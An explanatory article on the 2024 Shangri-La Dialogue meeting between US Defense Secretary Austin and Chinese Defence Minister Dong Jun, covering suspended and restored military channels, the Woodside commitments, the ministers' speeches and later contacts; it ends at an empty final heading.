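# The Austin–Dong Jun meeting at the 2024 Shangri-La Dialogue

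## Why had the US and Chinese defence ministers stopped meeting, and what did Woodside restore?

On 31 May 2024 the US Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, and China's Minister of National Defense, Admiral Dong Jun, met for 75 minutes in Singapore. The two countries' defence ministers had not held in-person talks since November 2022. In between, China had turned down a phone call from Austin and then a meeting with him, and most regular contact between the two armed forces had lapsed. At a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore that contact and to hold talks between their governments on artificial intelligence (AI).

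Austin and Dong met on the sidelines of the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual Asian security conference that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, has run in Singapore since 2002. Defence chiefs and heads of state, mostly from the Indo-Pacific, often attend, according to *The Latest on Southeast Asia* (2023) from the Washington think tank CSIS. Diplomats, academics, arms companies and journalists also attend, according to Michigan Public (2023).

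The ministers' speeches are public, but much of the weekend's business takes place in private meetings. On the opening day in 2023, China's minister met officials from Mongolia, New Zealand, the Philippines and Cambodia, while Austin met the Singaporean and Indonesian ministers and a group from all ten ASEAN member states, the South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese, US defence chiefs are in Singapore for Shangri-La Dialogue*. Such meetings are convenient for two governments on bad terms because both ministers are already in the city and neither has to visit the other's country. Austin first met a Chinese counterpart in person on the sidelines of the dialogue in June 2022. Garamone, in *Austin Meets With Chinese Counterpart in Singapore*, reported that officials had set aside 30 minutes and that the two men talked for nearly an hour, mostly about Taiwan.

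### The channels China cancelled in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China claims the self-governing island as its territory. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), responded to the visit with large exercises around Taiwan. On 5 August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight further steps in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). Five suspended civilian cooperation in areas such as narcotics, crime and climate change. The other three cancelled military contacts: the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and a "Theater Commanders Talk".

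The maritime meetings are the oldest of these. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, the US Navy sent carrier groups to confront the PLA over missile tests, and in January 1998 the two governments signed their first agreement on military consultation. It provides for a yearly meeting on encounters at sea, communication between the navies, and search and rescue, according to the South China Morning Post article *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*. Officers use the meetings to review unsafe incidents and discuss how crews should behave in future ones.

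The Defense Policy Coordination Talks bring together senior defence officials below the rank of minister. They began in 2005 as an annual exchange on policy, and in the years before 2022 they dealt mainly with crisis management. China had never before called off the policy talks, though it had missed maritime meetings, most recently in 2020, when the two sides quarrelled over the agenda.

A theatre commander is the officer in charge of all forces in a large region. Teng and Abbugao (2024) described a channel for calls that would connect the head of US Indo-Pacific Command with the Chinese commanders responsible for operations near Taiwan, Japan and the South China Sea. These officers command the ships and aircraft that encounter each other, so their line is the most useful one in an emergency. It was probably also the least established. In the translation from the China Aerospace Studies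 Institute (2022), a US Air Force research centre, China cancelled "the phone call" between theatre leaders, which sounds more like one planned conversation than a standing arrangement.

China's list left out contact between the ministers themselves. They had a defence telephone link, which the two governments agreed to set up in 2008. To use it, one capital sends the other a request for a call or video conference on encrypted lines, and the other side has 48 hours or more to reply, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023). The August announcement did not formally cancel the link, but during the Pelosi crisis neither Austin nor General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, could reach his Chinese counterpart.

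### From the last meeting to the refusal in Singapore

The ministers met once more on 22 November 2022, eight days after Biden and Xi had talked in Bali. Austin and General Wei Fenghe spoke for about 90 minutes in Siem Reap, Cambodia, where both were attending a regional defence conference. A senior US official quoted in *US, China defense chiefs meet in Cambodia* (Dunlop, 2022) said the two sides had agreed on the importance of restarting specific mechanisms and that Washington expected this to happen "in the months ahead". Xinhua's *China, U.S. defense ministers hold talks on ties in Cambodia* (2022) reported a shared view that the militaries should maintain contact and strengthen crisis management, but did not mention reviving what Beijing had cancelled. Wei also told Austin that the United States alone was responsible for the state of relations. None of the three channels resumed that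 winter.

On 4 February 2023, a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, while Beijing said it was for weather research. Austin asked to speak to Wei within hours, but Wei declined. Nearly a week later, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said the United States had failed to create "a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, as Radio Free Asia reported in *China's defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting*.

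The hotline equipment worked, but Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told Fortune that the two sides disagree about what a hotline is for. American commanders want to clear things up quickly, directly between generals. China's leaders decide slowly and collectively, don't let generals improvise, and suspect that Washington wants the line so it can talk its way out of the consequences of its own provocations. David Sedney, who negotiated the system for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff would pick up for test calls and holiday greetings, but on anything more sensitive they promised to call back and nothing happened.

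*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) takes its title from the Chinese objection that safety devices embolden a reckless driver. It also describes a case in which the link worked. In the autumn of 2020, Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not about to manufacture a crisis with China before the presidential election. Beijing thought American military action might be imminent and welcomed the call. In February 2023 it had no such fear and had little to lose by refusing a call.

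When General Li Shangfu succeeded Wei in March 2023, he was under US sanctions. The first Trump administration had imposed them in September 2018, when Li headed the PLA's equipment department, because China had bought ten Su-35 combat aircraft and equipment for S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia. The sanctions shut Li out of US export licences and the US financial system, as The Moscow Times reported at the time, but they did not forbid him to meet Austin. Austin asked for a meeting at the 2023 Shangri-La Dialogue. Lieutenant General He Lei, a member of Li's delegation, told the South China Morning Post that the PLA "formally rejected" the request on 29 May and that Washington's refusal to lift the sanctions was one of the key reasons.

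The sanctions can hardly be the whole explanation, because Wei, who was not under sanctions, had refused a call four months earlier. Chinese spokesmen also complained of US arms sales to Taiwan and reconnaissance missions close to China, according to the South China Morning Post's *China spells out 'obstacles' to resuming high-level military talks with the US*. Beijing also denied that there had been a break. *US 'creates obstacles' for military exchanges* (Jiang, 2023) reports that China's defence ministry insisted on 31 May 2023 that engagement had not been suspended, and that August a spokesman pointed to China's part in a US-hosted defence meeting in Fiji. Some contact did continue, but it did not include the ministers' meetings or any of the three cancelled channels.

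Austin and Li shook hands and exchanged a few words at the opening dinner on 2 June. The next day Austin told the conference he was "deeply concerned" by China's unwillingness to engage more seriously on crisis management, as DW reported in *US defense chief slams China over rejected military talks*.

On the day of that speech, the US destroyer *Chung-Hoon* was sailing through the Taiwan Strait with a Canadian frigate. A Chinese destroyer overtook it on the left and cut across its bow at 150 yards, and the American ship slowed to 10 knots to avoid a collision, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *USINDOPACOM Statement on Unsafe Maritime Interaction* (2023). The Chinese ship then crossed a second time, at 2,000 yards. Li responded on 4 June that foreign warships and aircraft should keep away from China's waters and airspace. He told the United States to "mind your own business", Michigan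 Public (2023) reported.

A phone call would not have stopped a manoeuvre that quick, but the missing channels would have mattered if the ships had collided. The theatre commanders had no line in use, and the meetings where officers normally review such incidents were not being held. Contact could also have been slow. After a US EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador, Freeman and McFarland write. Near misses had become common by the time of the ships' encounter. In remarks published by the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing, Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in the two years from autumn 2021, more than in the decade before.

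### What the two governments agreed at Woodside

After the Woodside summit, each government published a readout, an official summary of what it wanted known about the meeting. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). The table compares the commitments in these readouts with the list of August 2022.

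| Commitment | On China's 2022 list? | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level military communication | No, but largely lapsed | Leaders welcomed its "resumption" | "Resume", on the basis of equality and respect |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Yes, cancelled | Leaders welcomed their "resumption" | "Resume", on the same basis |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings | Yes, cancelled | Leaders welcomed their "resumption" | "Resume", on the same basis |
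| Theatre commanders' calls | Yes, cancelled | Both sides are "resuming" them | "Conduct" them |
| Government talks on AI | No | Needed to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety | Talks on AI, with no mention of risk |

At Woodside, the two presidents restored all three cancelled channels and top-level contact but added no new military channel, as Isaac Kardon pointed out the day after the summit in Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023). He thought Beijing habitually withholds defence contacts to show displeasure and later offers their return as a concession. In his view, the restored links could slightly reduce the danger of accidents but could do nothing about deliberate escalation. Rosie Levine was more hopeful in an analysis by Sung, Tsering and colleagues (2023) for the congressionally funded United States Institute of Peace.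 She called the military items the summit's most significant result and hoped they would end tit-for-tat cancellations. The record up to then favoured Kardon's view, since China had suspended and resumed military contact several times since the 1990s and nothing in either government's readout made another suspension harder.

The US and Chinese texts differ on calls between theatre commanders. The US text uses "resume", while the Chinese text uses "conduct", though it uses "resume" for every other item on the military list. This fits the suspicion that Beijing had cancelled a planned call in 2022, rather than a channel already in use. If so, the commanders' calls had the least precedent of the military commitments made at Woodside and were the closest to a new one.

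The AI talks were new and separate from the military items. In *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023), China's foreign minister listed the AI talks with climate under "global governance" and the four military items under a heading for military, security and law enforcement. The presidents did not agree to limit the use of AI in nuclear systems, despite speculation before the summit that they would. Matt Sheehan, writing with Huang and Kardon, called the agreement to talk "a modest deliverable" and noted that neither government had explained what form the talks would take. Diplomats opened the talks in Geneva in May 2024.

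### The restart, December 2023 to April 2024

China had no defence minister for Austin to meet at the time of the summit. Li had dropped out of public view in late summer 2023, and Beijing removed him in October. Contact therefore restarted one level down, on 21 December, when General CQ Brown, Milley's successor, spoke by video with General Liu Zhenli, chief of the PLA's Joint Staff Department. A Chinese spokesman credited the call with "positive and constructive outcomes", China Daily reported in *Video call between military chiefs of staff from China, US* (2023).

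On 29 December China appointed Dong Jun, a former commander of its navy, as defence minister. Dong was not under US sanctions. Washington had never lifted its sanctions on Li, so the obstacle that Beijing had named in 2023 disappeared only because China had dismissed him.

The two countries held the policy talks in January 2024, for the seventeenth time since 2005, and resumed the maritime meetings in early April. On 2 April Biden and Xi reviewed progress by phone, and the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (2024) lists military communication and talks on AI risks among the subjects.

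Austin and Dong spoke for the first time on 16 April 2024, by video. According to the Pentagon's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Call* (2024), Austin raised freedom of navigation in the South China Sea, Russia's war in Ukraine, North Korea and Taiwan. The Pentagon did not mention any discussion of AI. Five months after Woodside, it was still saying that both sides "will resume" calls between theatre commanders. These calls were the only military item from the summit not yet under way, and they were still outstanding when Austin went to Singapore.

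## What did Austin and Dong discuss and agree, and was it carried out?

Austin and Dong talked in private at the Shangri-La Hotel on the afternoon of 31 May 2024, for slightly longer than planned. Earlier that month the head of the PLA's international cooperation office and a US assistant secretary of defence had held talks by video.

Each government then gave its own account. The Pentagon published its *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Meeting*, and Vergun's *Austin Emphasizes Open Lines of Communication Between U.S., China Militaries* (2024) reports further details from a senior US official who was in the room. Senior Colonel Wu Qian, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, briefed journalists in Singapore. The Chinese column below combines his briefing with the ministry's news release, as reported in Global Times' *Chinese, US defense chiefs hold first in-person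 meeting since 2022* (2024) and Jiang's *Bottom line stressed at Sino-US defense talks* (2024).

| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Concern about "provocative" PLA activity; China should not use Taiwan's change of president as a pretext for coercion | An internal Chinese affair; the US broke its commitments by congratulating the new president and sending a delegation to the inauguration |
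| South China Sea | US forces will keep operating wherever international law allows; commitment to the Philippines is "ironclad" (official) | The Philippines broke its promises with outside support; US missiles there threaten regional security |
| Ukraine | China supports Russia's arms industry; the US and its allies will take further measures if this continues (official) | China arms neither side and controls exports of goods with military uses |
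| North Korea | Concern about provocations and help for Russia's war | No mention |
| Gaza | No mention | China wants a ceasefire; the US should drop its double standards |
| Nuclear, space and cyber capabilities | Austin voiced concern about China's build-up (official) | No mention |
| Theatre commanders' calls | Will resume "in the coming months" | Departments "will stay in consultation" |
| Crisis-communications working group | Austin welcomed plans to convene it by the end of the year | No mention |
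| Military academy exchanges | No mention | Among the next steps discussed |

On Taiwan, the ministers argued about events of the previous two weeks. Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist, had become Taiwan's president on 20 May, and the PLA then held what China called "punishment" drills around the island. Austin complained about the drills, and Dong complained about Washington's good wishes to Lai. Neither government reported the other's complaint.

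Dong's main grievance over the South China Sea was a medium-range missile battery that the US Army had brought to the northern Philippines for exercises in April. The Pentagon's readout did not mention it. According to Jiang (2024), in *Defense minister talks South China Sea issue with US counterpart*, Dong also accused Manila of "perfidy" over Second Thomas Shoal and attributed it to foreign encouragement. The Philippines keeps a small garrison on a grounded ship at the shoal, which China calls Ren'ai Jiao.

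Wu relayed Dong's answer on Ukraine, but some early coverage made the Chinese side look more evasive than it was. Breaking Defense's *Austin, Chinese defense minister meet for first 'constructive' face-to-face* (2024) reported that China had not commented on the Ukraine exchange.

### What was new

The ministers agreed on very little. Wu said both sides thought a stable military relationship was important and wanted more communication and exchanges, OPB reported. The Pentagon mentioned only continuing discussions about future contacts "at multiple levels".

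Biden and Xi had already agreed at Woodside to calls between theatre commanders, so Austin was repeating an earlier commitment. When journalists asked Wu whether the calls would resume, he didn't promise that they would or give a date.

The working group also predated the Singapore meeting. It first met by video on 28 and 29 October 2020, when officers discussed how to communicate in a crisis and how to prevent one, according to Republic World (2020). This was days before the US presidential election, amid rumours that the Trump administration might attack islands that China claimed, according to RSIS's *China-US Tension* (2020). The new element in Singapore was a target date, announced by the Americans, for reconvening the group.

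Most of the military channels between the two countries had already resumed by April, before the Singapore meeting. Teng and Abbugao made it sound as if the meeting had restarted them, opening their news agency report by saying that the two countries would resume military communications "in the coming months". In the Pentagon's readout, that phrase applied only to the commanders' calls.

### The commanders' call and the working group

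The first call took place on 9 September 2024, a little over three months after the Singapore meeting. Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan, head of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command, according to Smith's (2024) *Readout of Commander U.S. Indo-Pacific Command call with PLA Southern Theater Commander*.

The video call between Paparo and Wu came ten months after the Woodside summit. In that time, Chinese forces had repeatedly blocked Philippine vessels and had injured several Philippine servicemen at Second Thomas Shoal, as The Maritime Executive's *U.S. and Chinese Military Leaders Meet to Defuse S. China Sea Tensions* notes. Paparo urged Wu to reconsider the PLA's "dangerous, coercive and potentially escalatory tactics". The Chinese ministry reported only an in-depth exchange on "issues of mutual concern", according to Jiang's *Chinese,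 US theater commanders hold video call* (2024).

Global Times said the September call completed the restoration of every military channel agreed at Woodside. Each channel on the list had been restored, but this one was also meant to cover Taiwan and Japan, and the call reached only the commander for the South China Sea. The Eastern Theatre Command, which would lead any operation against Taiwan, did not take part.

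Paparo and Wu met in person later that month, at a conference of defence chiefs in Hawaii. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reported that Paparo stressed there that the two militaries needed sustained communication to reduce the risk of misperception. Beijing hosted another round of the policy talks that September.

The working group appears to have reconvened on time. In July the Pentagon still described a meeting by the end of the year as a possibility, according to Liu's *US-China high-level military dialogues gather pace; new crisis meeting on horizon*. Defense One's *US military needs to talk to China on space, cyber issues* (2024) reported that on 18 December 2024 Michael Chase, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for China, listed discussions in the group among the past year's mid-level talks, but the article gave no date for them.

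The two militaries held crisis communications talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the US side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy head of a regional bureau in the PLA's international cooperation office, led the Chinese side, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The policy talks are a step more senior, with a deputy assistant secretary and a Chinese major general leading the December 2025 round.

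Beijing called the Washington session the group's fourth meeting, while the Pentagon calls the group annual. Both can be true if the Chinese count starts in 2020 and the group has met every year since 2024. The group discusses crisis communication, but officers cannot use it to reach each other in an emergency. In November 2026 its members were still discussing "additional channels" and faster ways to communicate.

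### Contact between the ministers after Singapore

Contact between the two ministers broke down within six months. In November 2024, Austin asked to meet Dong in Vientiane, Laos, where both were attending a meeting of Asian defence ministers. Dong refused, and a US official said the Chinese had cited a recent arms sale to Taiwan, according to CNN (2024). Washington had approved the $2 billion package, including an advanced air-defence system, about three weeks earlier.

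Robertson (2024) wrote in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that Dong's refusal to meet Austin was the first such breakdown in a year. The two men sat in the same room for the group session the next day, and Austin called the refusal "a setback for the whole region", Newsday reported. He also played down any lasting effect, according to Reuters' *Chinese defense minister declines meeting with Pentagon chief* (2024).

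Dong did not attend the Shangri-La Dialogue in May 2025, the first for Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth. The Financial Express reported that China instead sent a delegation from the PLA's National Defense University and did not explain the decision.

Hegseth and Dong held a teleconference in September 2025, Reuters reported, and met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October. The meeting also lasted about 75 minutes, according to a pool report in Bloomberg's *Hegseth Voices Concern Over China's Naval Activity Near Taiwan* (2025). It took place 17 months after Austin and Dong met in Singapore, which had ended an 18-month gap.

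That weekend Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military communication channels and said relations had "never been better", as AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels* reported. Such channels had existed for years, as NDTV's *US, China Agree To Reboot Military Channels To "Deconflict And Deescalate"* (2025) noted, so his announcement, like Austin's in Singapore, was less new than it sounded. At the policy talks in December, the US side again asked for "a wider range" of military communication, according to the Pentagon's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025).

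In May 2026 Hegseth accompanied President Donald Trump to Beijing, the first visit to China by a US defence secretary in nearly eight years, according to The Star's *US defence secretary joins Trump on China trip in rare diplomatic move* (2026). CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* reports that Dong attended the talks between the two delegations and that observers saw him speaking with Hegseth at the state banquet. China's defence ministry later confirmed that the two had discussed military ties (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese, US defense chiefs discuss military ties during Trump visit*).

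Two weeks after the summit, Dong missed the Shangri-La Dialogue for the second year running, Michigan Public reported. "I wish my counterpart was here," Hegseth told the conference, according to Citizen Digital's *Pentagon chief says US seeks 'stable equilibrium' with China in Asia*. Dong's absence was no sign of a general freeze, since he had just seen Hegseth in Beijing, but the two countries' defense ministers were no longer meeting in Singapore.

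The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that officials were discussing better channels in September 2026, ahead of a visit by Xi to Washington. By November there were reports that Hegseth and the head of Indo-Pacific Command might soon visit China. Asked about the reports, a Chinese spokesman neither confirmed nor denied a visit and said the two defence establishments were coordinating "on dialogues at different levels", according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026).

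### Do such talks reduce the danger?

After the Singapore meeting, Amanda Hsiao, a China specialist at the International Crisis Group, told DW's *US, China seek guardrails as Taiwan tensions persist* (2024) that regular communication would "reduce the odds of miscalculation". Chase described how this might work for cyber operations, where one side may not realise how seriously the other takes a certain activity. If Washington explains clearly in advance how it would respond, it can deter the activity or at least prevent a misreading.

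Cao Yanzhong, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, told Global Times that meetings between ministers can constrain front-line forces when they come into contact. There is little sign that the Singapore meeting did so in the months that followed. In April 2025 US officers were still holding maritime talks in Shanghai about "unsafe and unprofessional" behaviour by Chinese ships and aircraft, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025). The more modest claim that talks prevent some accidents is hard to prove or disprove, because prevented accidents leave no trace.

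Kurt Campbell, a senior official under Biden, was more sceptical, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2025 that China had "resisted establishing and codifying even basic rules of the road". The Watch, a US military magazine, quoted him and added that the talks of 2024 and 2025 had not produced "a reliable crisis communications link". Campbell overstated the lack of rules, because the two militaries have had written rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014. At a meeting in Shanghai in November 2026, they reviewed how well each side was following them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). The magazine's point about the crisis link is harder to dispute, because the working group was still looking for better ways to communicate that month.

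Dong's refusal in Laos fits Isaac Kardon's view that Beijing withholds defence contacts to show displeasure, and contacts used this way can close when they are needed. But the refusal did much less damage than the break of 2022, when China also cancelled working-level meetings. This time Chase could still point to a functioning working group a month later, and the maritime talks went ahead in the spring. Beijing had chosen, and perhaps learned, to show displeasure at ministerial level and leave the lower channels open. Those channels have not yet been tested by a shock as large as Pelosi's visit.

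China replies that this criticism is wrong about the cause of the danger. After the refusal in Laos, Wu Qian said that the United States was entirely responsible, and that Washington could not undermine China's core interests over Taiwan and still expect to engage with the Chinese military "as if nothing is wrong", CGTN's *U.S. responsible for failure of the China-U.S. defense ministers' meeting* (2024) reported. On this view, a hotline doesn't address the cause, and Washington should stop arming Taiwan and backing China's rivals.

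US arms sales and patrols plainly add to the friction, but Beijing has not applied its own principle consistently. In May 2024 Dong accused Washington of "severely violating" its commitments over Lai's inauguration, but still met Austin less than two weeks after the event. In November Beijing called off a meeting over an arms sale. The choice seems to have depended on what Beijing wanted from the relationship at the time. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, September 27, 2024* (2024), for example, interpreted China's renewed military diplomacy as an effort to steady relations before a new US administration. The reply also fits poorly with the clashes at Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese crews were confronting Philippine boats rather than American ones.

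Dong's limited authority is a separate reason for doubt. Breaking Defense pointed out that a Chinese defence minister has no command authority and mostly conveys China's positions to foreigners. Dong also had less standing than his predecessors, Wei and Li, because unlike them he did not belong to the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi that commands the PLA. This may help explain why Wu would not commit to a date for the commanders' calls. Rank cannot explain everything, though, since Beijing refused Austin's request to meet Li in 2023, when Li had a seat on the commission.

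Dong's weak position makes the commanders' line more important, but that line also depends on individuals. Asia Society (2025) reported that Wu Yanan was among several senior officers missing from the November 2025 commissioning of China's newest aircraft carrier, a ceremony he would normally have attended.

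## What did the two ministers tell the conference?

Austin addressed the conference on 1 June, the morning after the private meeting, and Dong addressed it on 2 June. They spoke to 581 delegates, including 32 government ministers, according to IISS (2024), the official report by the conference's organiser, the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Both men said they wanted to prevent war in Asia. To do so, Austin proposed closer cooperation among America's partners, while Dong proposed a region without military blocs or outside interference.

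### Austin's "new convergence"

Austin began by discussing his meeting with Dong, which he called frank. "Dialogue is not a reward. It is a necessity," he said. Mothership (2024) reported that Austin had also told Dong he would answer if Dong called about an urgent matter. This offer was also a reproach, because Wei had refused Austin's call about the balloon.

Most of the speech concerned alliances. The United States has traditionally organised its Asian alliances on a "hub-and-spokes" model, in which it is the hub and has a separate treaty with each ally. The Philippines, for example, signed a Mutual Defense Treaty with the United States in 1951, and Japan has its own treaty. Neither treaty obliges Japan and the Philippines to defend each other, so if China attacked a Philippine warship, the Philippines could invoke its treaty with the United States but could not require Japan to help.

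Austin said a "new convergence" was replacing this model. Breaking Defense's *Defense Secretary Austin promotes new ‘unique’ Pacific ‘network of partnerships’* (2024) reported that he meant "a set of overlapping and complementary initiatives and institutions" rather than one alliance. He said the countries involved shared a belief in sovereignty and international law, free movement of goods and ideas, freedom of the seas and skies, openness and accountability, and the equal dignity of every person. He said they also wanted to settle disputes through dialogue and "certainly not through so-called punishment", a criticism of the term Beijing had used for its recent drills around Taiwan.

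Several of Austin's examples fit the old hub-and-spoke model better than the new one, because each paired the United States with a single partner. The United States and Japan were developing an interceptor to destroy hypersonic missiles as they glide towards their targets. The United States and India had made progress on jointly producing fighter-jet engines and armoured vehicles. American forces were also helping the Philippines to track ships in the South China Sea. India is not a treaty ally, so working with it extends the American network beyond formal alliances, but the partnership is still bilateral.

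Links between the partners themselves are better evidence for Austin's claim. Breaking Defense listed a forces agreement between Australia and Japan, defence deals between South Korea and Australia, and Japan's first weapons export, which went to the Philippines. Japan and South Korea had also agreed with the United States to share real-time data on missiles.

Austin also wanted to connect the countries' arms industries. On 31 May the United States endorsed a statement of principles whose signatories promised to expand production, share information and standardise equipment. Breaking Defense found the wording vague. The Strategist's *Building the Indo-Pacific defence industry base* described the American offer as "a more general and gentle version" of what Washington had already done for Australia. Canada's defence minister told the conference that his country would join.

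Austin promised that this progress would last "for the next decade and beyond". Defense News interpreted the promise as reassurance for countries that feared the network would break down if Donald Trump returned to the White House. After Trump returned, Hegseth told the same conference in 2026 that Washington was "charting a new course for our alliances and partnerships" (Olay, 2026, *Hegseth outlines U.S. vision For Indo-Pacific at annual Asia Defense Summit*).

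### Was this an Asian NATO?

Cao Yanzhong, the PLA researcher who had defended ministerial meetings to Global Times, asked Austin whether Washington was planning a NATO-like system in Asia and said NATO's expansion had led to the war in Ukraine. Austin said he "respectfully" disagreed about Ukraine, and much of the room applauded. Hauslohner and Shepherd's *U.S., China lay out competing security visions for Asia-Pacific* reported that Senator Chris Coons found the applause striking because he often heard Cao's version of events in the Global South.

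On Asia, Austin replied only that "like-minded countries" were working towards a common vision. He could have given a firmer answer, since nothing he described included a promise like the one NATO's members make to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. His reply to another question showed how selective the cooperation is. Chung Min Lee, who chairs the IISS advisory council, asked whether the United States would help South Korea acquire nuclear-powered submarines, like those Australia is to receive under its AUKUS pact with Britain and the United States. Austin said it was "highly doubtful" that Washington could take on another such project in the near future.

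The American alliance under most strain was the one with the Philippines. The evening before Austin spoke, the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, had told the conference that the death of a Filipino through a wilful act would be "very, very close" to an act of war. He said it would "almost certainly" cross a red line and that his country's treaty partners held the same standard. Ivan Watson of CNN asked Austin whether such a death would bring the US–Philippine treaty into play. Austin called the American commitment "ironclad" and spoke of dialogue to prevent such a death, but he did not answer the question. Hauslohner and Shepherd wrote that Marcos had described a trigger for an American military response, which is firmer than his words in the IISS account and much firmer than anything Austin said.

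A few hours after Austin's speech, Lieutenant General Jing Jianfeng, deputy chief of the PLA's Joint Staff Department, gave China's rebuttal to about 50 invited journalists at the hotel. He said the American strategy was meant "to create division, provoke confrontation and undermine stability", DW (2024) reported. He also attacked "exclusive military clubs" such as NATO and the Quad, which brings together the United States, Japan, India and Australia, according to *China’s Vision for Global Security* (2024), a commentary by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Austin had tried to answer this charge in advance in his speech, saying the convergence he described was "about coming together, and not splitting apart", as NBC San Diego's *Austin reaffirms U.S. commitment to Indo-Pacific* (2024) reported.

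### Dong's case against blocs

Dong spoke for 35 minutes. Without naming the United States, he blamed it for the region's tensions, according to Yew's *Beijing accuses ‘external forces’ of escalating tensions in the region* (2024). He said most Asian countries had suffered under imperial powers. Their people, he said, therefore opposed any attempt to turn them into "vassal states" or draw them into "bloc confrontations", as Radio Free Asia's *Chinese defense minister denounces 'outside forces' at security forum* (2024) reported.

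His alternative was the Global Security Initiative, Xi Jinping's programme for international security, which stresses dialogue, opposes military blocs and holds that countries can only be secure together. Dong said that one deep cause of the present wars was that others had long ignored some countries' security concerns, according to Xinhua's *China promotes open, equal security cooperation to anchor stability, development* (2024). The idea has an obvious appeal for small states, but it offers no way to decide between two countries whose concerns conflict, as China's and the Philippines' do at Second Thomas Shoal. Beijing has kept promoting the idea, and Chinese state media still presented it as "an alternative approach" at the 2026 conference, as the Gansu provincial government's *China's security vision resonates at Shangri-La Dialogue* shows.

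Dong repeated China's old pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which other countries have no way to verify. Jiang (2024), in *China emphasizes non-proliferation efforts at Shangri-La Dialogue*, reported that Dong also ruled out using or threatening to use them against states that have none. Dong said China was willing to be the first to sign the protocol to Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, under which nuclear powers would promise to respect the zone. This was the most concrete offer in the speech.

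Dong spoke more harshly about Taiwan, which he placed "at the core of China's core interests". He accused Taiwan's ruling party of pursuing independence step by step, and outside powers of helping it with arms sales, legislation and official contacts. He said anyone who dared to separate Taiwan from China would "only end up in self-destruction". He also said China had shown great restraint in the South China Sea, but that its restraint had a limit. Defense News reported that Rory Medcalf, an Australian security scholar, called Dong's address the "most consistently intimidating speech" China had given at the conference.

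Dong ended with six proposals for the region, which IISS recorded:

- respect every country's legitimate security concerns
- make the international order fairer
- make full use of existing regional security bodies
- expand open and substantive defence cooperation
- set an example of cooperation at sea
- strengthen security governance in emerging areas such as new technologies

These are mostly aims rather than plans. Dong was more specific about defence cooperation, offering other countries' officers training and "tailored courses" in China's military education system. The offer also complicates the contrast he drew with Washington, because China was building military partnerships too.

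### The attack on "technology blockades"

In his final proposal, Dong urged countries to reject "overstretching the concept of national security" and using "technology blockades" to prevent other countries' technological development. Earlier in the speech, he said that decoupling, cutting supply chains and building "a small yard with high fences" would find no support in the region. IISS does not record him naming a particular technology or suggesting a specific rule or forum in these passages.

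The United States calls its policy "small yard, high fence." It says it strictly guards a few sensitive technologies, such as advanced computer chips, and leaves most other trade alone. Dong objected that a government can stretch "national security" to cover almost anything it wants to keep from a competitor.

Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, partly supported this complaint later that day. In *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Ng (2024) said that the yard had grown over time and that it was unclear how governments could fence off sensitive areas without seriously disrupting world trade. But he also pointed out that China had banned exports of the technology for making rare-earth magnets, which many electronic devices need. Beijing was therefore using the kind of restriction that Dong condemned.

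Austin treated technology as something for partners to develop together. Besides the interceptor and the jet engines, his visit produced a memorandum with Singapore on defence innovation, and the industry statement emphasised protecting intellectual property. Neither minister spoke at the conference's separate session on AI and warfare.

### Dong's answers to his critics

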